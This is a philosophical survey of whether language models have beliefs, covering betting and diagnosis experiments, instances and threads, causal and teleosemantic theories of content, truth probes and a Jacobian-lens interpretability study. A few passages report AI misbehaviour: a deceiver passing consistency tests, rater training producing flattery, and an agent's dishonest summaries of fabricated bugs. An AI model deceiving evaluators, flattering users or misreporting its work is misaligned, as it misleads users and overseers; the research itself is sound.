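In this test, the predictions put the most capable models' outputs in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in those outputs. Both figures were much lower for less capable models.

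A more demanding version used the instructed thresholds and a single α and β for all three framings. Smolin and Wilder fitted this version to two domains and used it to predict decisions in the third. For example, they fitted it to Werewolf votes and survey forecasts, then predicted decisions about kidney screening. They also tested it on a withheld framing, and then on a framing and a domain withheld together. Predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but got worse for the weaker ones. This is better evidence of belief than the main result, because a rule that carries over from one domain to another is unlikely to be a peculiarity of some set of prompts.

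The smaller models were sensitive to framing and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take an equivalent decision that was worded differently. For example, one might screen a patient at a threshold of 20 per cent but decline the matching bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this rational, but they suggest that a weaker model can have a degree of belief that affects all its answers without reliably converting it into numbers. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to using the thresholds in its instructions.

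A researcher may not need sixteen prompts to measure a capable model's belief. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive success of all the other answers combined. It was a noticeably poorer predictor for the weaker models. The comparison also favoured the weaker models, because Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if all sixteen answers were in a usable format. For Llama 3.1 70B, that left 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases.

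### Studies that find inconsistency

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models, and compared the models' confidence with their behaviour.

One of their tests used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the models' training data ended. They obtained each model's confidence in an event, then gave it the market's odds and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that is 70 per cent confident should bet against the event if the market puts it at 90 per cent, because the event is overpriced by the model's own estimate. The models bet on the side their own confidence favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models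 were able to compare a probability with the odds, since they bet perfectly on a fair coin at mistaken odds.

Pal and colleagues gave two versions of the instructions, one in which every dollar was worth the same and one in which each further dollar was worth less. The directions of a model's bets correlated at around 90 per cent across the two versions. So the models had fairly stable dispositions to bet and to state confidence, but their bets did not match their stated confidence. A dispositionalist who gives priority to action would treat the bets as showing what the model believes and the stated confidence as a misreport, while one who gives priority to what a model says when asked would say that the bets go against its belief. A dispositionalist who counts both should probably say that these models are in-between cases, like Schwitzgebel's Geraldine.

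In another test, Pal and colleagues asked models trivia questions and offered them a search tool to use when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but on one of the two measures of confidence, Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no such relation. In a third test, they told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give up an answer more readily when it is unsure of it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open ones. Across all the tests, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with accuracy but only 0.17 with calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

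*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap. Models often gave useful estimates of their confidence but kept answering when the penalty for a mistake was high enough that they should have declined.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, designed a test that requires no assumption about how a model values the different outcomes. (Wilder is also an author of this paper.) For example, a model may give many patients a 30 per cent probability of heart disease but diagnose only some of them as ill. If those it diagnoses as ill have the disease more often than the others, its decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. If the stated probability expressed the model's whole belief, its decisions would add no information about who is ill.

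Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases in each, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed, but the failures were mostly small. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict the true diagnosis reduced the error by an average of about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15 per cent for Llama. They also checked whether a higher stated probability moved a model's choices steadily towards the options that suit an ill patient. It clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on children with fever. The other six were compatible with a weaker version of the requirement.

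These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model accepts a bet only when it is at least 40 per cent confident, although the odds make the bet worth taking at 20 per cent. Pal and colleagues would count it as inconsistent whenever its confidence lies between the two. In Smolin and Wilder's main analysis, the same model is perfectly predictable, because they estimate the threshold from its behaviour. Their study measures whether a model's decisions vary with its confidence, while the betting test measures whether its bets are the ones its confidence and the odds justify. For a dispositional theory, the first is the more basic requirement, because a person who is too cautious with bets still has beliefs about what she is betting on.

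The choice of models explains part of the remaining difference. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and Smolin and Wilder also found that less capable models were less coherent. But this does not explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The subject matter may have contributed, because a kidney prompt supplies a fixed set of facts, whereas a question about a company's revenue in 2027 does not, and the model may use different facts each time. Smolin and Wilder also asked for reasoning before every answer, while one of Pal and colleagues' methods for measuring confidence required a single-letter reply. Finding out how much each of these differences matters would require running both tests on the same models.

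Other studies compare a model's probabilities with each other rather than with its decisions. If a model estimates that half of all patients with a certain profile smoke, and gives the smokers a 40 per cent chance of disease and the others 20 per cent, it should give 30 per cent to a patient with that profile whose smoking status is not stated. Yamin and colleagues found substantial errors of this kind, including in models that did well on their other tests. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also conclude that models' probabilities do not consistently follow probability theory. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models come closer to the correct rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

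These findings are a good reason not to treat a model as an ideal reasoner, but little reason to deny that it has beliefs. People make the same kinds of errors, as Smolin and Wilder point out, so a theory that required coherent probabilities would imply that hardly anyone has beliefs.

### Weights, instances, personas and threads

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities stronger models give within a single conversation are mostly coherent, but that probabilities from different conversations often conflict. Whether these conflicts amount to incoherence depends on whether the beliefs belong to the model or to each conversation. Two people can disagree without either being inconsistent, and the same may be true of two conversations with one model.

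The function *f* from strings to probabilities belongs to the weights, given a rule for sampling. An instance is the weights together with the particular text in the context window. If that text is c, the instance's dispositions are the part of *f* that covers inputs beginning with c:

P_c(r | s) = P(r | c s).

The weights fix the dispositions of every possible instance, but different instances have different dispositions. If a user mentions that her name is Ana, the instance in that conversation is disposed to call her Ana and other instances are not, so the belief that her name is Ana belongs to that instance. Almost every instance is disposed to answer "Paris" to a plain question about the French capital, so it is natural to attribute the belief that Paris is the capital of France to the model as a whole.

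Smolin and Wilder's main result depends on agreement between instances. Each of their prompts stands alone and repeats the description of the case, so the probability one instance states helps predict the decision another makes. To measure how much instances differ, they ran a branching experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about the unknown fact for each of 30 cases per domain. Smolin and Wilder then sampled five probability estimates from each piece, for a total of 750 per model and domain.

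They then calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers about one case that comes from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Suppose the five pieces about a patient lead to average answers of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. These averages have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the answers that follow any one piece also have a standard deviation of about 7 points, the correlation is 0.5. The actual correlations were typically around 0.5, so about half the disagreement over a case depended on which reasoning the instance had in its context, and the rest arose after that.

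The correlation does not measure how large the disagreement was, since it could be 0.5 even if every answer fell within a point or two of the others. A second part of the experiment is more informative. Smolin and Wilder predicted an instance's decisions and probabilities from the answers of another instance, first one with the same reasoning and then one with different reasoning about the same case. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the reasoning was the same, but they were usually still useful when it differed. This suggests that some of a model's dispositions about a case are shared by its instances and others belong to one instance. Both models tested were weaker than the strongest in the main study, whose instances may agree more closely.

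Other philosophers attribute beliefs to something between the weights and the instance. One candidate is a model in a particular persona, and Smolin and Wilder cite Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin's *Where Is the Mind?* (2026) among the works that distinguish the candidates. Wilder asks whether a model that behaves very differently in different personas is a platform for several agents, each with its own beliefs, or one agent whose beliefs underlie all the personas.

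Whether beliefs belong to the model, the persona or the instance affects how a dispositionalist treats role play. If the geography teacher who gets everything wrong is a separate believer, the dispositionalist can treat "Lyon" as the teacher's normal output rather than as an abnormal output that masks the model's belief. But a persona covers many contexts, and we have to read them to decide which ones contain the same character. Attributing beliefs to personas therefore leaves the dispositionalist with the same difficulty she had with normal conditions. She avoids it if she attributes beliefs to instances, because she can identify an instance's context as a bare string. But an instance writing a story about a French government in Lyon may have stable dispositions within that context, so she then has to say whether it believes the story.

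Chalmers argues that the interlocutor in a conversation with a language model is a thread, a virtual entity bound to the memory of that conversation. A thread is a series of computational steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the step before. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) sets out the argument. The model's weights are a poor candidate for the interlocutor because they are only numbers and compute nothing until hardware runs them. A particular machine is a poor candidate because the operator may send successive messages to different machines. A running copy of the model spread over several machines is also a poor candidate, because the operator can change the model partway through the conversation without seeming to destroy the interlocutor.

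The thread suits a dispositionalist who wants to avoid presupposing content, because it is defined only by where text goes, not by what the text means. But its dispositions can change abruptly. If the operator replaces the model after the third message, the thread may still answer "Paris" but give a different birth year for a minor architect. This is acceptable if we attribute dispositions to a thread at a particular time, as we do with people, who also change their minds. The thread and the instance then have the same dispositions at any one time, and the two accounts differ only about what survives from one message to the next.

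Congdon objects that one could change models after every token and probably still get a coherent reply, so threads may exist only at a very fine scale, if at all. He also argues that talk of quasi-beliefs is of limited use when one instruction to play a villain can reverse them. The first objection does show that a text can be coherent without a continuing believer that has stable dispositions. The second is less of a problem, because an instruction can change what an instance outputs while leaving it disposed to give its earlier answers once the user ends the game. The branching experiment also found that even instances with different reasoning have much in common.

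### What the hidden number is about

Smolin and Wilder chose the proposition themselves, so their formula does not have to mention it. The formula works like a small Ramsey sentence because it requires only that each case have a number related in certain ways to the prompts and outputs.

The decisions do not even determine which way round the number goes. Let w = 1 − z. Since logit(w) = −logit(z), the formula for a decision can also be written

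logit Pr(a = 1 | w) = α − β · logit(w),

and it fits the data exactly as well. If we take w as the degree of belief, the model that screened the patient at the 20 per cent level was 75 per cent confident that the patient was ill, and its aims were the reverse of what we supposed. Smolin and Wilder exclude this reading by requiring β to be positive and by treating the stated probability as an estimate of z. Both choices are sensible, but they depend on knowing what "probability", "screen" and "has chronic kidney disease" mean in English. Yamin and colleagues say openly that a model which passes their tests is only indistinguishable from some rational agent with the reported belief, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass them too.

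On the text-matching hypothesis, z could also be the degree of belief that the model attributes to a competent doctor whose text it is continuing, rather than the model's own. One number would still account for all sixteen answers, and adding a second would not improve the predictions, because the model's own opinion of the patient, if it had one, would never affect its output. The twin model raises the same difficulty, because if we exchanged "kidney" and "liver" throughout the training text, the vocabulary table and the prompts, the experiment would give every patient the same z as before.

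The method could still narrow the range of possible contents. People can have kidney disease without a diagnosis, so an experimenter could add prompts about whether a doctor has diagnosed the patient. If one number predicted the answers about the disease and a different number predicted the answers about the diagnosis, the model would be distinguishing the two, and any assignment of contents that treated them as the same would be wrong. The experimenter would still rely on her own understanding of the prompts to say which number was about the disease.

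## What causes, training history and internal states add

The number that Smolin and Wilder inferred could be about kidney disease or about what a doctor would write, and a model's outputs fit both interpretations. Which interpretation is correct might depend on facts beyond the model's output dispositions, such as what causes its internal states, what training selected those states to do, and how they work together.

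Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take five conditions for mental representation from existing theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, belong to a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five and so represent the world. They leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. However, meeting the five conditions might not settle whether a given state is about France or about texts.

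### Causes and information

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that p if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. Neither definition relies on the notion of meaning, so a theory can use information to explain content without presupposing it.

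The best-known evidence that networks carry information about more than their inputs comes from an experiment with Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate program that predicts some feature from a network's activations alone (the numbers the network computes while processing an input). Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probe predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

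We can ask whether the activations change when a square changes during a game, but the capital of France stays the same. The probability that Paris is the capital is 1 given any activation, so on Dretske's definition, taken at face value, every state of the network carries this information, including states that have nothing to do with France. On the weaker definition no state carries it, because nothing can raise a probability that is already 1.

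A defender of the theory can reply that if the French government had settled in Lyon, people would have written that Lyon was the capital, and training on their text would have produced different weights. This is a good reply, but it makes the content of the belief depend on a causal chain from France through human writing to the network.

Goldstein and Levinstein see no objection to a causal chain in which cats cause people to write about cats and that writing causes a language model's activations. They add that a state can represent something that is not among its causes. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

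The activation carries information about every link in the chain, including the text, so this information alone doesn't settle which link the activation is about. Jerry Fodor proposed a way to choose among a state's causes. A mule painted to look like a zebra may make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras cause that thought. Zebras would still cause it if nobody painted mules. Fodor concluded that the thought is about zebras, because the mules' effect depends on the zebras' effect and not the other way round.

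For a text-only model, Fodor's rule seems to imply that the network's activations are about text rather than the world. Paris can affect the network only through strings, so the city's effect depends on the strings' effect. The strings' effect doesn't depend on the city's, because a string of the right shape would produce the same activation even if a random process had typed it.

Someone who thinks the state is about the city could answer that no single string is responsible for activating it. "Paris" and "巴黎" share no characters, but people use both to write about the same city. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same internal features activated for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. Features like these could group translations without anyone having to judge what they mean, which output dispositions alone did not seem able to do. The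 city naturally explains why these strings belong together. But the state could still be about the strings as a group, since they activate it just as reliably.

Causal theories also face the "horse or cow" problem that Boghossian raised for dispositions. Suppose a model reads about Paris, Texas, enters the state it usually enters for the French capital, and outputs that the town is on the Seine. The model seems to have confused two places. But if the state is about everything that activates it, then it represents "the French capital or the Texan town", and the model has not confused anything. According to Millière and Buckner, the usual solution is to distinguish what a state responds to from what it has the function of responding to.

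### What training selects for

A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts helped our ancestors survive by pumping blood. Teleosemantic theories explain content in a similar way, by what a system's states did that led to their selection. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Karen Neander's example of toads, which have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution favoured these states because they helped toads catch more flies.

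Language models did not evolve, but training adjusts their weights to reduce error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is similar enough to natural selection to make sense of the difference between working properly and malfunctioning, even though mutations are random and adjustments to weights are not.

The dispositionalist could not draw this difference when a model dropped a carry in long sums. If the training text contained correct sums of long numbers, training selected the network for predicting them, so the dropped carry is a malfunction rather than a correct computation of some other function. But the training text contains only finitely many sums, so a function like quus could have reduced the error just as much. The history of selection therefore does not by itself show that training selected the network for addition.

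It is also unclear whether training selects for truth. The first phase favours adjustments that make the next token in the text more probable, whether or not the text is true. If most of the training text claims that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model that repeats the claim is doing what this phase selected it to do. On a teleosemantic theory, this counts in favour of the text-matching hypothesis. Millière and Buckner grant that next-token prediction does not seem to give a network's states functions concerning the world.

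The network might nevertheless predict text by tracking the world. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth in at least some domains. If tracking capital cities helped a network predict sentences about them, training selected its states both for tracking the cities and for predicting the sentences. The toad's state is ambiguous in the same way. It helped toads catch flies by responding to small, dark, moving things, and philosophers disagree about whether it represents flies or small, dark, moving things.

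Training on human ratings may strengthen the case that a model's internal states track truth. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that this later phase of training selects internal states for their contribution to factually accurate replies. If so, a model could represent the world without a camera or a body, and adding a camera would not by itself make it do so.

This is probably the strongest historical argument for the truth-telling hypothesis, but raters reward what seems accurate to them. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If the raters share a misconception, training rewards it. The states might therefore have the function of producing replies that raters approve of. Raters know the capital of France, so on this subject they approve of the accurate replies, and the history of rewards cannot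 show which function the states have. If a program checks the answers instead, as it can with arithmetic, the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of them, though it still depends on how someone wrote the program.

Raters also must understand a reply before they can judge it, so a theory that appeals to their judgements makes the model's content derived, just as borrowing meanings from English did.

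### A copy made by chance

Suppose that a machine fills a file with random numbers and, by coincidence, they are exactly the weights of a trained model. The file has the same function *f* as the trained model when it is used with the same vocabulary table and software. Donald Davidson described a human version of this case in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him.

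A purely dispositional theory implies that if the trained model believes that Paris is the capital of France, the chance copy believes it too. A theory that relies only on internal structure implies the same, because the two models also have identical activations.

On a teleosemantic theory, the copy's states have no functions, since nothing selected them. The copy therefore cannot malfunction, and if it fails to carry a digit when adding, it has not made a mistake. Its states presumably represent nothing.

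A causal theory gives a less uniform result. No text shaped the copy's weights, so its tendency to answer "Paris" has no causal link to Paris. But when English speakers question the copy, their word "France" does have a causal link to France. The copy's response to that word could then be about the country, although its answer would still have no causal link to the city.

The copy would pass the same tests as the trained model and send travellers to the right station, so anyone who attributes beliefs in order to predict outputs has no reason to treat the two differently. But the copy gives the right answers by luck. If Lyon had been the capital, training would have produced a model that answered "Lyon", whereas the randomly generated copy could have been exactly as it is. A supporter of causal or historical theories can reasonably say that the kind of dependence on the facts that the trained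 model has is part of what makes a state about France.

On some teleosemantic theories, history can also change what a model believes without changing anything in the model. Suppose a company generates a vast number of random files and keeps the one that answers geography questions correctly. On these theories, the file's states acquire functions when the company decides to keep it, because the company selected it for accuracy. Similarly, whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it, even when nobody can tell by looking. Nobody could detect content that depends on such a history by examining only the model's outputs and activations.

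### The same outputs from a different machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without any intelligence of its own. Programmers list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each user input, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and outputs the next line. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processes that produce it, a view he called psychologism.

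We can imagine a similar table that lists a language model's next-token probabilities for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, inputs of just 100 tokens would require 50,000¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nobody could build this table, but it would have the same function *f* as the model. Real models do not work this way. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that does not appear in the training data.

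If belief consists only in output dispositions, the lookup table believes that Paris is the capital of France. A dispositionalist could accept this or, following Schlosser, require the dispositions to have suitable causal bases. The table's answers about France have no common basis, so changing the entry for one question would leave the other answers unchanged. In a system where a single state underlies many answers, changing that state should change them together.

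Researchers can test for such states by altering activations. When they changed the activations that represented a square in the Othello network, the predicted moves changed as if the square itself had changed. This test is necessary because a probe might learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from a record of the moves, even if the network did not represent the board. The network's internal workings may still be untidy, as Goldstein and Levinstein cite later work which suggests that it relies on thousands of narrow rules.

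Block's machine shows that two systems with the same outputs might differ in whether they have beliefs. But neither this example nor Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of stored representations settles what a system's beliefs are about. On structural theories of representation, what states represent depends on how they are arranged. A map represents a region because the distances between its symbols mirror the distances between places. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that Llama 2 models' activations for cities and landmarks contained the locations of those places in a simple geometric form, although the models had learned only from text.

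A structural theory could settle what the twin with exchanged city names believes. The twin is the same network, so it has the same internal map, with its state for "Lyon" where the original has its state for "Paris". If position on the map determines content, the twin's state for "Lyon" is about Paris, regardless of who wrote the training text.

But Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that several networks of physical properties could have the same structure, so structure alone does not settle which of them a state refers to. Millière and Buckner add that structural correspondences are easy to find, so a correspondence can help to fix content only if the system's success depends on it. Even this requirement may not rule out the text-matching hypothesis. Writers tend to mention nearby cities together, so an arrangement that mirrors the geography of France may also mirror a pattern in texts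 about France. A language model's success at predicting text could depend on either correspondence.

### Four criteria and the search for truth

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. A person who prefers a bet on rain to a bet on snow shows which she thinks more likely, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not want them. Its activations, however, are open to inspection. They suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, by which the network marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to produce its output. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

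- **Accuracy:** The marks are mostly correct on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** The marks are roughly consistent, extend to sentences built with words such as "and" and "not", and stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** The marks affect what the model outputs in the way that beliefs should.

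Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with Davidson's principle of charity. They require accurate marks rather than reasonable ones because truth is easier to check and true beliefs would help to explain why models perform so well. They include uniformity largely for practical reasons. A network could track the truth by a different method for every subject, but researchers would then have no general way to read its beliefs.

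No single criterion is enough to show that the marks represent truth. Researchers have to test accuracy on well-settled facts. Most of these facts are also widely believed and easy to verify online, so accurate marks might represent one of those properties instead. Coherence has a similar limitation, because what most Westerners believe may be roughly consistent too.

The first attempts to find truth in activations had this weakness. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on negated sentences in 2023, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would score about 50. Accuracy fell this far even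 when they included some other negated sentences in the training.

Later work has overcome part of this problem. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark (2024) found a clear separation between true and false statements in large enough models. Marks and Tegmark could also change whether a model treated a statement as true by altering its activations. Bürger and colleagues concluded that models have two directions related to truth, one general and one that reverses for negated sentences.

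Two directions would explain why the early probes failed. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified version, the part of the activation that concerns truth is

t·g + t·n·q,

where g is the general direction and q is the one that reverses. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot separate the two, because n is always 1, so it may learn to look for g + q. If g and q are perpendicular and have length 1, the score of a sentence is t(1 + n). True affirmative sentences score 2 and false ones score −2, but all negated sentences score 0, so the probe has to guess. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can look for g alone.

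Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether language models have beliefs. They cite Goldstein and Levinstein's view that the evidence about use remains unclear.

Even a representation that met all four criteria would not show what a model's beliefs are about. Testing accuracy requires sentences we know to be true, and testing coherence requires knowing which sentences mean the same thing. In both tests, we assume the sentences have their English meanings. The tests could show that a model marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but not what makes the sentence, as the model processes it, about France.

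### Labelling a state by what it makes a model output

Another method identifies internal states by the words they dispose a model to output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens and apply it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each token it has a long list of numbers that each layer updates. The researchers calculate how a small change to the list at one layer would change the lists at the final layer, from which the token probabilities follow. They then average the results:

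J = average of ∂h′/∂h.

Here h is the list at the chosen layer and h′ is the final list at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final lists into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Roughly, a small push in the "Paris" direction would, on average, raise the score of "Paris", now or later in the text, more than an equal push in any other direction.

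In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent among the labels. When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made up of the labelled directions and a remainder. The labelled part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

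The directions do more than make the model output a word at once. In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it. While the model read this message, the researchers pushed its activations towards "lightning". The model did not output "lightning" until it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with people's access to their own thoughts, since they can describe a deliberate plan but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

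The method comes close to a dispositional theory of internal states. Its definition avoids presupposing content because it is stated in terms of activations, tokens and average effects, and each token is just a number in a table. The average also provides normal conditions that nobody has to choose by reading the prompts. But the method yields words rather than beliefs, and we supply the content when we read "Soccer" as the name of a sport. The direction for token 7 has the label "Paris" in the original model and "Lyon" in the twin, which has the same network but a different vocabulary table. We therefore cannot determine from the label which city the state is about.

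A list of words is also not a proposition. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" in the activations does not show how the concepts are related. "Paris", "capital" and "France" might all appear whether a model took Paris to be the capital, denied it or was writing a quiz. The method can also miss information that a model uses. The model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" was not among the leading labels. The word did appear when the model was asked about the time of the events. Labelling states by their outputs may therefore identify what a model is ready to report but miss much of what it represents.

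The researchers have evidence that states identified in this way guide more than reports. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. When they then tested it without interruptions, on summaries of work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The score rose again to 0.22 when they removed the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection. Changing what the model would have said therefore also changed what it did, as we would expect if the same state guided both.

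### Whether to start from the inside or the outside

Chalmers wants researchers to identify propositional attitudes and not just concepts, a project he calls propositional interpretability. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, a system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Researchers would also have to identify the type of attitude. Chalmers's long-term goal for the project is "thought logging", building a system that records an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. A person still believes that Paris is the capital of France when she is asleep, and thought logging would have to cover a network's weights as well as its activations because Chalmers locates such inactive beliefs in the weights.

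Friedman and Duede object that researchers cannot identify attitudes by looking inside a network unless they also study its behaviour in many situations. They use Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. A person accepts something when they treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not they believe it. A travel planner may accept that a train will be on time when arranging a day trip, but not when a late arrival would mean missing a flight. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief should respond to evidence. A probe might find the same mark of truth whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it, so researchers have to change the stakes and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

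Friedman and Duede also warn that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. In the Othello network, probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". They also cite research on weakly electric fish, in which scientists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. The scientists realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals were mainly attempts at communication, and that prey produced narrower ones. They then found that the fish had a mechanism for processing the narrow signals. Friedman and Duede recommend studying language models by varying their training, prompts, tools and conversation history. They think this could answer many practical questions before anyone settles whether models have mental states.

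Internal states and behaviour provide complementary evidence. Examining activations can rule out a lookup table, which behaviour alone cannot do, and varying the stakes in behavioural tests can help distinguish belief from acceptance. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like representation to affect output, so they need behavioural tests as well as probes. Neither kind of evidence seems able to rule out text-matching, because a state about France and a state about what texts contain could have the same activations and the same effects.

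The combination could be circular as an explanation of content. If an activation is about Paris because it promotes the output "Paris", and the output is about Paris because of the activation that produced it, neither explains why the other is about the city. Lewis's method could remove this circle by defining the internal states and the outputs together, without assuming the content of either. But the resulting pattern would fit the original model and the twin equally well. We would still have to know who wrote the training text, or how the people reading the answers use the two names, to say whether the pattern concerns Paris or Lyon.
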